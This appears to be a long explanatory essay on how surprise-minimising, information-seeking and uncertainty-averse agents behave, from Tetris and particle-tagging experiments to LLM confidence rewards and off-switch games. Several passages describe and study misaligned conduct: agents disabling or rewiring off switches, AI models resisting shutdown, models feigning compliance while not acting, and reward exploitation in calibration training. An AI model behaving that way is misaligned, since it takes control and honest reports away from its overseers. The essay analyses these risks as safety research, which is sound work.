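An AI whose goal was certainty could find an empty room and stay there instead of emptying the world. Critics of the free energy principle call this the dark room problem. If people and animals act to minimise surprise, they should shut themselves away somewhere dark and quiet, but they don't. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes this objection, concluding that "There's more to life than that," in a passage quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

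Friston's reply in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* is that surprise depends on the agent's own model. Natural selection and experience give an agent expectations, and most agents do not expect to live in the dark. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 1/1,000 to being in the dark at any waking moment. Each moment in the dark room has a surprise of about 10 bits. If the model gives a probability of 1/16 to each new event in a meadow, each moment there has a surprise of only 4 bits, so the animal goes outside. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about the prior preferences in expected free energy, and notes that a bat might be happy to stay in the dark.

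The reply answers the objection, but it also means that the theory can't predict whether an agent will leave the room unless someone examines the agent's model. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* calls the problem easily dismissed, because an agent's model "may or may not specify darkened rooms as characteristic".

It also matters whether experience can overwrite the agent's expectations. An agent that estimates probabilities by counting what it has seen will be surprised by the dark at first. After 99 dark moments out of 100, it gives darkness a probability of 0.99, and another dark moment carries about 0.01 bits of surprise. An agent that learns all its expectations this way needs some other reason to leave the dark.

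### Playing Tetris to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that learn their expectations from scratch. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives the reward

$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the new state of the game or simulated body, and $p_{t-1}$ is a probability distribution that the agent has fitted to the states it has met so far in the same episode. The reward is surprise with its sign reversed, so familiar states score best.

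If a square on a Tetris board has been empty 95% of the time, keeping it empty has a surprise of 0.07 bits and filling it has a surprise of 4.3 bits. The board starts empty, so an agent trained to keep it looking familiar has to keep clearing rows. After training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost games, matching an agent rewarded for not losing. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it.

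The researchers also put novelty-seeking agents in the same worlds. In Tetris, the agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. The novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on a treadmill, "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls".

SMiRL agents did not sit still because their environments changed even when they did nothing. In Tetris, for example, blocks keep falling whether or not the player acts. Berseth and colleagues chose such unstable environments deliberately, and measured the instability by comparing SMiRL and novelty-seeking agents with one that acted at random. Relative to the random agent in Tetris, the SMiRL agent lowered the estimated entropy of the states it visited by 11.9, while the novelty-seeking agent raised it by only 1.5, since the falling blocks already produced plenty of variety. In the Atari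 game *Berzerk*, the SMiRL agent lowered it by only 2.9 and the novelty-seeking agent raised it by 17.2. Little happens in *Berzerk* unless the player acts, so an agent can avoid surprise by doing almost nothing. The researchers therefore expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

The agents could also accept surprise now to avoid more later. In a maze where enemies chased the agent, the doors to a safe room moved between episodes. An agent trained on the SMiRL reward alone did not explore enough to reach the room. When the researchers added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, the agent learned to search for the doors, which raised its surprise early in the episode and greatly lowered it afterwards.

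A designer can steer such an agent by choosing what it finds familiar. Berseth and colleagues started some Tetris agents with a picture of a box or a checkerboard in their memory, as if the agents had already seen it, and the agents arranged their blocks to resemble it. The picture served as a prior preference. Without such a preference, the agent's success depended on its goal happening to match the game's, which it did because losing and falling over were unusual events.

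### Watching the particles or stopping them

In Tetris, the agent sees the whole board. An agent that sees only part of its world could avoid surprise by looking away from whatever moves. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021), by several of the same researchers, tested how such agents behave when given different goals.

The paper illustrates the problem with a cartoon of an agent outdoors with a goat. If the agent's goal is to make its next observation predictable, it goes wherever there is least to see. If its goal is to be certain about the present state of the world, it looks for the goat but lets it move in ways the agent can predict. If its goal is also to keep the state of the world the same, it finds the goat, builds a fence around it, and then builds itself a house to keep out the weather.

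The main experiment put an agent with no assigned task in a simpler world with two rooms, one empty and one with particles moving around in it. The agent could see only a small area around itself, and it could permanently stop a particle in view by "tagging" it. In the larger version, the world was 15 by 15 squares, the agent saw a 5 by 5 area, and there were five particles.

Rhinehart and colleagues trained agents on several rewards. Let $o_t$ be what the agent sees at step $t$, $\hat b_t$ its belief about the world just before seeing it, $b_t$ its belief just after, and $\bar b$ the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. As before, $D$ measures how far one distribution is from another.

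- *Predictable observations* is the SMiRL reward applied to what the agent sees, $\log p(o_t)$.
- *Information gain* is $D(b_t \,\|\, \hat b_t)$, or how much the agent learned by looking.
- *Certainty* is $-H(b_t)$, which is highest when the agent is sure about the present state of the world.
- *A stable world* means a low value of $H(\bar b)$, the entropy of all the states the agent believes the world has been in.

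A small example shows how these come apart. Suppose there is one particle, which jumps at random among four places until the agent stops it. In the long run, the agent faces these amounts, in bits per step:

| What the agent does | Surprise at what it sees | Information gained | Uncertainty about where the particle is now | Entropy of where it has been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides in the empty room | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
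| Watches the particle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stops the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent trained to make its observations predictable can hide, which avoids the surprises it would meet on the way to the particle. An agent trained to gain information should watch the particle and never stop it, because a stopped particle provides no new information. An agent trained only to be certain can do equally well by watching a single particle or stopping it. With five particles and a small field of view, it cannot watch them all, so stopping them is the better way to be certain. Only the goal of a stable world favours stopping even a single particle that the agent can see clearly.

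The trained agents' behavior was largely consistent with this arithmetic. The agent rewarded for predictable observations often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. The agent rewarded for information gain found the particles and watched them, so it scored high for keeping them in view but low for stopping them. The agent rewarded for a stable world sought the particles out and stopped them. Rhinehart and colleagues tested each method in 150 episodes and report that their best agents came close to expert performance in several of their worlds.

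Rhinehart and colleagues' main method, IC2, uses the reward $-D(b_t \,\|\, \bar b)$. Averaged over an episode, this is roughly the entropy of the agent's beliefs minus the entropy of the states visited, so the agent gets a bonus for being uncertain at the moment. The researchers added this bonus to encourage exploration. But in the one-particle example, it would exactly cancel the penalty for hiding, and an agent that stayed ignorant forever would score as well as one that had stopped the particle. The formula alone therefore does not explain why their agents left the empty room, as they did in the experiments.

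Agents behaved similarly in other environments. In a Doom arena with approaching monsters, the information-gain agent turned until it saw a monster close by, then kept it in the centre of its view. The IC2 agent kept turning and reliably shot the monsters. In a room with a bouncing box, the IC2 agent usually froze the box. An agent rewarded for both stability and information gain tended instead to trap the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing in a tiny space. The researchers suspect that the remaining movement gave this agent some extra information.

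An agent trained to reduce uncertainty has reason to control only what its model of the world includes. If the model leaves out a goat whenever the goat is out of sight, the agent has no reason to look for it. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate explorer, rewarded for going where the agent's model was poor, and used the explorer's experience to improve the model.

Being held still did not harm the particles, but it would presumably harm the goat in the cartoon. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if someone used their stability rewards around living things without safeguards, "the agent may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it expected cooperation to be a better way of avoiding future uncertainty. They also expect several such robots in one place to try to trap or disable each other. They did not test either prediction, but both follow from a reward that treats an unpredictable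 animal the same way as an unpredictable particle.

### The noisy television

Agents that seek surprise have the opposite problem, which researchers call the noisy television. For example, a robot might explore a maze for a reward equal to its surprise, $-\log_2 p(o_t)$. A new corridor might earn 10 bits the first time and almost nothing once the robot has learned to predict it. A television in the maze shows one of 1,000 pictures at random whenever the robot presses a button. Each picture has a probability of 1/1,000, so each press earns about 10 bits however many times the robot has pressed before, and the robot stops exploring to watch television.

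The information-gain agent in the Doom arena did something close to this. Because the monster moved randomly, the agent learned something new about its position with every look, even long after it had learned how monsters move. Berseth and colleagues note that rewards for learning progress, which Schmidhuber proposed, avoid this problem.

### Language models rewarded for confidence

Since 2025, researchers have also rewarded language models for being certain. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and chooses each from a probability distribution. In the usual training for mathematics, a model practises on problems with known answers, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, removed the answers. Their method, RENT, uses the reward

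$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. The model earns more when it hesitates less.

This improved the scores of six small models. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, include two useful comparisons. One rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the right format, and the other gave out rewards at random:

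| Training reward | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) | Harder competition problems (AIME) | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 11.0% | 50.2% |
| Right format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Confidence (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 27.0% | 57.7% |

Random rewards achieved about a third of the average gain, so not all of it came from the confidence signal. The researchers also trained and tested the models on the same questions, without showing them the answers, except on GSM8K, where they kept the test questions separate. On GSM8K, RENT raised the score of one model, Mistral-7B, from 38.1% to 49.2% but made little difference to the other five, and the format reward did slightly better for three of those five. The large gains are therefore mostly evidence that a model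 can do better on a fixed set of questions by practising on them without being given the answers.

Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that a model can be confidently wrong, which could make their method "fail catastrophically", and that using it in the real world without safeguards could be dangerous.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the danger. They analyse rewards that come from the model itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers, and argue that all of them sharpen what the model already prefers. The simplest case is majority voting, where the model answers a question many times and earns a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. If that answer has probability $p$, the best response to one round of this reward is to change the probability to

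$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, and a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The probability of the common answer rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. If the common answer is right, the model has improved. If the other answer is right, the model's chance of giving it has fallen from 40% to 8%, while its reward has gone up in every round. In practice each training step goes only part of the way, but in the same direction.

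He and colleagues tracked this by training a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

With about 17,000 problems, majority voting at first did at least as well as training with the real answers. Later, the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers varied the training settings for five such methods, and performance eventually got worse with nearly all the combinations. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

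Some of the failures resemble the dark room. A short or repetitive response gives the model less to be unsure about, just as an empty room does. One method scores a response by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores about 0.00003, so the model learns to write very little. With methods that average the entropy over the tokens, a model can lower the average by repeating itself.

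*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found both problems in programming. Within 90 training steps, responses from models trained for certainty shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and repetition increased at least seventeenfold. A model trained on whether its programs worked still wrote responses of about 5,300 tokens. The models trained for certainty became much more confident but no better at solving problems.

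These rewards still have uses. He and colleagues found that training on a small set of questions avoids the collapse. They also trained the model on problems where its most rewarded answers were mostly wrong, and it could then solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Making a model more decisive can help wherever its first preference is sound. In the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for success. The model must already be reasonably likely to produce good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness. They think the reported gains come mostly from bringing out abilities the model already had.

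### Overconfidence and rewards for calibration

Models also become overconfident when developers reward them only for right answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. It became more accurate but also more overconfident. When the reward is either 1 or 0, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so the model has no incentive to remain uncertain. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on right and wrong answers became more confident in the key tokens of its wrong solutions than in those of its right ones.

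Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, rewarded a model for right answers and added a small reward for either low or high entropy, to push it towards or away from certainty. Rewarding low entropy made the overconfidence worse, and rewarding high entropy reduced it. In another run, they kept the model's entropy close to its starting level. Its accuracy on competition problems still rose, so at least this model could get better at mathematics without becoming more certain. It also ended up more accurate than a model whose entropy they had allowed to collapse.

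A developer can instead reward a model for calibrated uncertainty, or confidence that matches how often it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$ after each answer, and gave it the reward

$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge predictions. Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 1, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. If it states 0.7, its expected reward is 0.49, the highest it can get with that answer. In general, an honest model with a chance $p$ of being right expects $p^2$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

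Small changes to the formula can spoil this. Suppose a developer replaces the Brier score with another standard measure, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Doing so earns a higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice. Models exploited badly designed calibration rewards and lost accuracy mainly on harder questions.

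Damani and colleagues found that training with the Brier score reduced calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the error was 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers and 0.03 for one trained with the Brier score. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the errors were 0.46 and 0.21, so the calibration partly carried over.

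Ma and colleagues dispute that this calibration comes without a loss of accuracy. When they used the same reward on a different model and harder mathematics, it lowered accuracy compared with rewarding right answers alone. They prove that when a model is overconfident, but at least somewhat more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, a training step that improves its accuracy tends to worsen its calibration, and vice versa. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best model that training could reach, not the steps toward it. Ma and colleagues instead reward the reasoning for being right and, separately, the stated confidence for being accurate. This cut the calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and kept the accuracy of ordinary training.

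### Being certain, being right and knowing what the user wants

The RENT formula contains only the model's own probabilities. A calibration reward also contains $c$, which depends on an answer key, so a model can't earn the full reward just by becoming more confident. Rewarding certainty makes a model more accurate only to the extent that its more confident answers are already more likely to be correct.

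Neither formula includes what the user wants. Suppose someone asks an assistant to tidy a folder of photographs, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants them sorted and a 40% chance that she wants the duplicates deleted. Training of the kind He and colleagues describe would make the assistant settle on sorting and become surer with each round, without any new information about her. A calibration reward could teach the assistant to report accurate probabilities, such as this 60%, but only if somebody recorded what users really wanted and scored the reports against that record. Even then, the assistant would be rewarded only for stating the right number, so it would need a separate reason to ask her, such as a goal of serving her.

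The entropy in these methods measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, not about what the user wants. A model may split its probability between "delete" and "remove" when it is certain what the user wants, or assign high probability to each word of "Which would you prefer?" when it has no information about the user's preference. Yang and colleagues make the related, more general point that token entropy, stated confidence and agreement in meaning measure different things and may rank the same responses differently.

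None of these experiments put a person with an off switch in the agent's environment, so they did not test whether the agent would let a person stop it. The particles and monsters could not give orders or object to what the agent did. The language models mostly answered questions with fixed answers, such as mathematics problems, and Prabhudesai and colleagues compare their model's situation to an exam, where it cannot ask anyone for help.

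## What does each kind of agent do when a person reaches for the off switch?

Unlike the experiments with surprise-avoiding and information-seeking agents, the off-switch game includes a person. The comparison below is an illustration, not a published result. It gives several agents the same beliefs and choices, and changes only their goals.

### Several goals and one switch

As in the earlier example, a robot thinks its proposed action is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. It can disable the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or wait for her decision. She makes no mistakes, so the robot sees a 30% chance that she will press the switch. Her decision therefore has an entropy of

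$$0.7\log_2\frac{1}{0.7} + 0.3\log_2\frac{1}{0.3} \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the robot can also rewire the switch so that pressing it sends the robot a message but doesn't stop it. Suppose too that the robot can learn what she wants only from her decision, not from how the action turns out.

| What the robot does | Expected surprise | Expected information gain | Expected value to the human |
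|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the switch and acts | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 |
| Switches itself off | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Waits, with a working switch | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 7 |
| Waits, with the rewired switch, and acts whatever she decides | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 1 |

An agent that only wants to avoid surprise will not wait for the person to decide, because it can't predict the decision. It knows that its action will go ahead if it overrides the person and won't if it switches itself off. Both outcomes are certain, so it is indifferent between them.

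An agent that wants to gain information waits, so at first it looks just like the robot in the off-switch game. But it learns 0.88 bits whether or not a press stops it, so it has no reason to care which kind of switch it has.

The agent that serves the human prefers the working switch because it is worth 7 to her, while a broken one is worth 1. If someone else had cut the wire, this agent would still stop when the message arrived, because it would learn from the message that the action was worth −20. A test with a working switch cannot distinguish this agent from the information seeker, but a test with a broken one might.

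An active inference agent also weighs its prior preferences. Suppose these cover only whether the action goes ahead. The agent picks the option with the lowest expected free energy:

| Probability the designer gives to the action going ahead | Disable the switch and act | Switch itself off | Wait | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 1.49 | Switches itself off |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | Waits |
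| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.22 | Disables the switch and acts |

The same formula produces all three behaviours. The agent waits if the designer's figure is between about 29% and 88%, regardless of the action's value to the human. A designer could instead give the agent a strong preference for stopping when told to, and it would then obey because of that preference.

### When the agent expects to keep running

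The surprise avoider is indifferent only because the game ends after one move. Suppose it could run for another 100 moments, with an average surprise of 0.5 bits in each. Its total surprise would be 50 bits if it kept running and 0 if it were off, so it would switch itself off. Now suppose the designer prefers positive scores and gives the agent, for each moment it runs, 1 point minus its surprise in bits. Running would earn 50 points and being off would earn 0, so the agent would resist being switched off.

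Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that it can change them when the agent can die. They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. Their model implicitly gives death a value of zero. They show that a version of AIXI that already knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. The reward in the Tetris experiments was the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so an agent with that reward would prefer to be switched off if being off counted as zero.

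These results depend on how theorists interpret a shortfall in AIXI's mathematics, where the probabilities of its next observation can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues treat the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests treating it as ignorance about what comes next. A designer could easily make such a choice without noticing that it affects shutdown.

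The information seeker has more to lose from a working switch. Suppose it expects to learn $L$ more bits later if it is still running. Waiting at a working switch gives it 0.88 + 0.7$L$ bits on average, and disabling the switch gives it $L$. It disables the switch once $L$ exceeds about 2.9 bits, which is very little for an agent that could run for years. It would prefer the rewired switch to either option, since that provides both her answer and all the later learning.

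The serving agent may also expect to be useful later, but any benefit would go to the human. If she knows about it, she takes it into account when deciding whether to press the switch.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, reaches similar conclusions about two of these goals. Ring and Orseau imagined agents whose programs the environment could rewrite, and gave them a "delusion box" that let them replace what they observed. Their prediction-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, so it uses the box to feed itself an easy sequence. It then earns the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact, so it comes to behave much like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It also faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it must learn about the world to stay safe but makes prediction errors while it learns.

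Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box, because it would learn nothing from a sequence it chose itself. It tries to survive too, but only so that it can keep learning. They offer arguments rather than full proofs, and conclude that this agent may suit general AI best because it behaves as its designers intended. But its designers intended it to learn, so it would have the same reason to protect its program from them as from anyone else.

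### What the example leaves out

The first table assumes that the robot can disable the switch without any surprising consequences. But its owner would probably react, and the robot might not be able to predict how. Suppose her reaction carries 5 bits of surprise. A robot that looks only one step ahead would then wait, which carries 0.88 bits, rather than disable the switch. But if she makes a fresh decision every day, the total surprise from waiting exceeds 5 bits by the sixth day. A patient robot might therefore disable the switch and accept her reaction to avoid more surprise later.

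Patience can also make an agent more cooperative. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) observes that an agent trying to minimise surprise in the long run will gather information in the short run, much as if it were curious. A patient agent of this kind might therefore ask its owner many questions until it could predict what she would forbid, and then stop proposing those things. It would seem considerate as long as learning about her was easier than stopping her from intervening.

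The example also favors the serving agent, because the human in it never makes the mistakes that can lead such an agent to act without her.

### People as a source of unpredictability

To an agent that wants a predictable world, a person who can intervene is a source of surprise. The forum post *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy* illustrates this with a chess game between Alice and Bob. Each yes-or-no choice open to Bob doubles the number of positions Alice has to consider, so three choices leave her with eight. Reading his mind would tell her which position was coming, and taking away two of his choices would leave only two positions. The post counts both as gains in Alice's power, although only taking away choices restricts Bob.

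An agent can also change the person. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that systems trained to recommend content over long periods have a direct incentive to shift their users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Such a system can have this incentive without a goal of reducing uncertainty, because predictable users help it get clicks.

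Making people more predictable need not harm them. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021), an account of people and robots working together, treats action as a way of making a system less surprising. Two colleagues who agree on a routine make each other more predictable in this way. A reader commenting on the chess post argued that agents who deal with each other repeatedly, and can both gain, do best by being honest and cooperating. The post's author replied that an AI planning far enough ahead might see the universe's energy as a fixed supply to compete for, and cooperate only until it could win. Neither tested these predictions.

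Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that human intervention is a problem for almost any fixed goal, not only for a goal of being certain. An AI neither controls nor fully predicts people's power to override it. If people intervene with probability $v$, and an intervention sets back the AI's goal by $L$ on average, the AI expects to lose $vL$. Suppose the goal is worth 100 when nobody interferes, and an intervention that would take away 60 has a 10% chance of happening. The AI then expects 94, and anything that makes people less likely to intervene brings that closer to 100.

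This gives the AI an incentive but does not determine what it will do. Clark says it might comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge or remove them, depending on the tradeoffs. A goal of promoting human welfare would rule out removing humanity, but not necessarily influencing the people who hold the switch, who are so small a share of the population that harming them might hardly affect total human welfare.

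A surprise avoider and Clark's agent object to different interventions. If people switch a machine off every night at ten, the shutdown carries 0 bits of surprise, so the surprise avoider has no reason to object, while an agent with a long task loses hours of work. In an emergency, when people most need an off switch, the surprise avoider has the stronger objection because it does not expect the shutdown.

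Clark's argument applies only to an agent that doesn't expect being overruled to correct its errors. If an intervention reveals what people want, an agent that serves them may prefer to leave the off switch working. Clark adds that an agent certain of its goal may also leave it working if it expects people to catch its mistakes. For example, a forecasting system whose only goal was accurate prediction would have reason to let engineers stop it if they usually did so to replace a broken sensor.

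### Does minimising free energy mean seeking power?

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of many goals to make the same things useful, such as survival and resources. Some people in the alignment debate have equated it with minimising expected free energy. They point out that active inference does not specify how far ahead an agent should plan. They argue that the natural answer is its whole life, which for an AI might never end. Its total expected free energy is then infinite, but it can still do better by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. An AI might also come to believe, perhaps by reading about the theory, that it is an agent that minimises free energy, and put that belief above the preferences its designers gave it.

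The equation is too strong, because in the second table the agent that switches itself off minimises expected free energy just as correctly as the agent that disables the switch. This leaves the ordinary claim that an agent with preferences about the future usually has to keep running to satisfy them. An infinite total doesn't strengthen that claim, because we can't use it to rank one plan above another.

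Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, give a more formal argument that a drive to reduce uncertainty can make an agent seek power even when power brings no immediate reward. They rewrite AIXI's planning as minimising expected free energy, and base their argument on empowerment, the measure of an agent's influence that Wilson and colleagues used in their maze. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many options and one with few, and both give the same immediate reward. An agent that seeks only reward may be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more options, and being switched off would leave it with no options at all.

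Their proof shows only that the gap between the agent's policy and the best policy shrinks to zero as the agent learns. That makes the agent's estimate of its empowerment accurate, but the proof doesn't show that the best policy leads to the states with the most empowerment. An agent can also reduce its uncertainty without gaining control, as the information seekers did when they watched the particles. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) lists six commonly cited instrumental goals, including self-preservation and freedom from interference, and assigns each to curiosity, empowerment or both, but it doesn't derive these assignments.

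### What else the agent values

Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem about instrumental convergence in 2021. Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The theorem relies on counting the ways of assigning rewards that favour each choice. In a simple version, an agent can either shut down and stay in that state for ever, or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states. If someone assigns four different rewards to the four states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, a patient agent does better by staying on.

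Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. With 100 such states, by the same count, the agent should nearly always choose Dreamland. If this prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make AIs harmless. But it may be wrong because any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case we learn little from counting states about whether an agent would resist shutdown.

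Thorstad also distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies this distinction to off switches. Even if staying on would help with one of an agent's goals, concluding that the agent will resist shutdown requires further assumptions about its other goals and how much weight they have.

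The philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an agent will prevent people from pressing a shutdown button whenever it prefers what would happen if they didn't press it. One condition is that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad adds an earlier step, in which a person asks the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer to comply once somebody has asked. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when told to.

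This is a good reply for an agent that cares about people, but it doesn't help with an agent whose only goal is to avoid surprise. Suppose that, in the first example, the human warns the robot that she intends to stop it, and the probability that she will press the switch rises from 30% to 95%. For the serving agent, the action is now 95% likely to be harmful, so the value of acting falls from +1 to −18.5 and the agent stops. For the surprise avoider, the entropy of her decision falls from 0.88 to 0.29 bits. Waiting is now a better option than it was, but disabling the switch is still better because it reduces the entropy to 0 bits. Thorstad says that anyone who argues that an agent will resist shutdown must assume something about what else the agent values. A designer who makes reducing uncertainty the agent's only goal makes that assumption true, because the agent values nothing else.

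Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence for resistance thin. In the leading study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in Grok 4, which needed stronger wording. Researchers at DeepMind then found that explaining exactly how to comply removed the resistance in the three models they tested. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from one task.

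*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person hands an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or pass its work to a replacement. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed in 26.4% of trials, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 43% of these cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but, according to the record of its actions, never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. Agents blocked the outcome in 24% of trials when they faced deletion and in 12% when they faced restriction.

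These results answer Thorstad's complaint about relying on a single task, but the agents were often making a decision someone had left to them rather than defying a direct order. Zhang and colleagues measure behaviour and make no claim about intent, so their results don't show whether any of the agents wanted to reduce uncertainty.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also describes an attempt to use entropy differently, to remove the motive for resisting shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues reward agents for being as likely to have a short run as a long one. If a run can last two steps or five, the ideal agent chooses each half the time, so the run's length has 1 bit of entropy. Such an agent has no preference for a longer run, and it doesn't need to be uncertain about what people want. Thorstad objects that it will pass up long runs even when it could do much more good in them.

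### How much of the contrast survives

Either kind of agent may accept or resist being switched off. Among agents that reduce uncertainty, a surprise avoider may switch itself off, an information seeker may wait, and an active inference agent may obey because its designer gave it a preference for obeying. An agent that is unsure what people want may ignore a person whose judgement it distrusts.

The agents still differ in what would change their behavior. If the action might do ten times as much harm, so that the worse outcome is −200 instead of −20, acting without asking is worth −53 to the human and waiting is still worth 7. The serving agent then has a much stronger reason not to disable the switch. The figures in bits all stay the same, so the agent that reduces uncertainty has no new reason to act differently.

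## Does an AI that is unsure what people want also try to become sure?

Usually it does, but only up to a point. An assistant that doesn't know what its user wants will, on average, serve her better if it finds out, so learning about her is one of its instrumental goals. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell explains that a machine that thinks it knows the objective never asks permission, because it assumes its plan is right. A machine that knows only part of the objective may have reason to "check with the boss". It has no reason to ask once the answer couldn't change what it does or wouldn't be worth the trouble.

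### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an assistant is cooking dinner for its owner and thinks there is a 10% chance that she has given up meat. Beef stew is worth +10 to her if she eats meat and −30 if she doesn't. Vegetable stew is worth +4 either way. Cooking beef without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 on average, which is more than the vegetable stew's 4. If the assistant asks first, it can cook the right dish each time, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 on average, so her answer is worth 9.4 − 6 = 3.4.

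The assistant also doesn't know whether she would like red or blue napkins, and thinks each is equally likely. The right colour is worth 1 to her and the wrong colour 0. Answering any question annoys her, which lowers her utility by 1.

| Question | Uncertainty the answer removes | Value of the answer | Value minus the nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still eat meat? | 0.47 bits | 3.4 | 2.4 |
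| Red napkins or blue? | 1 bit | 0.5 | −0.5 |

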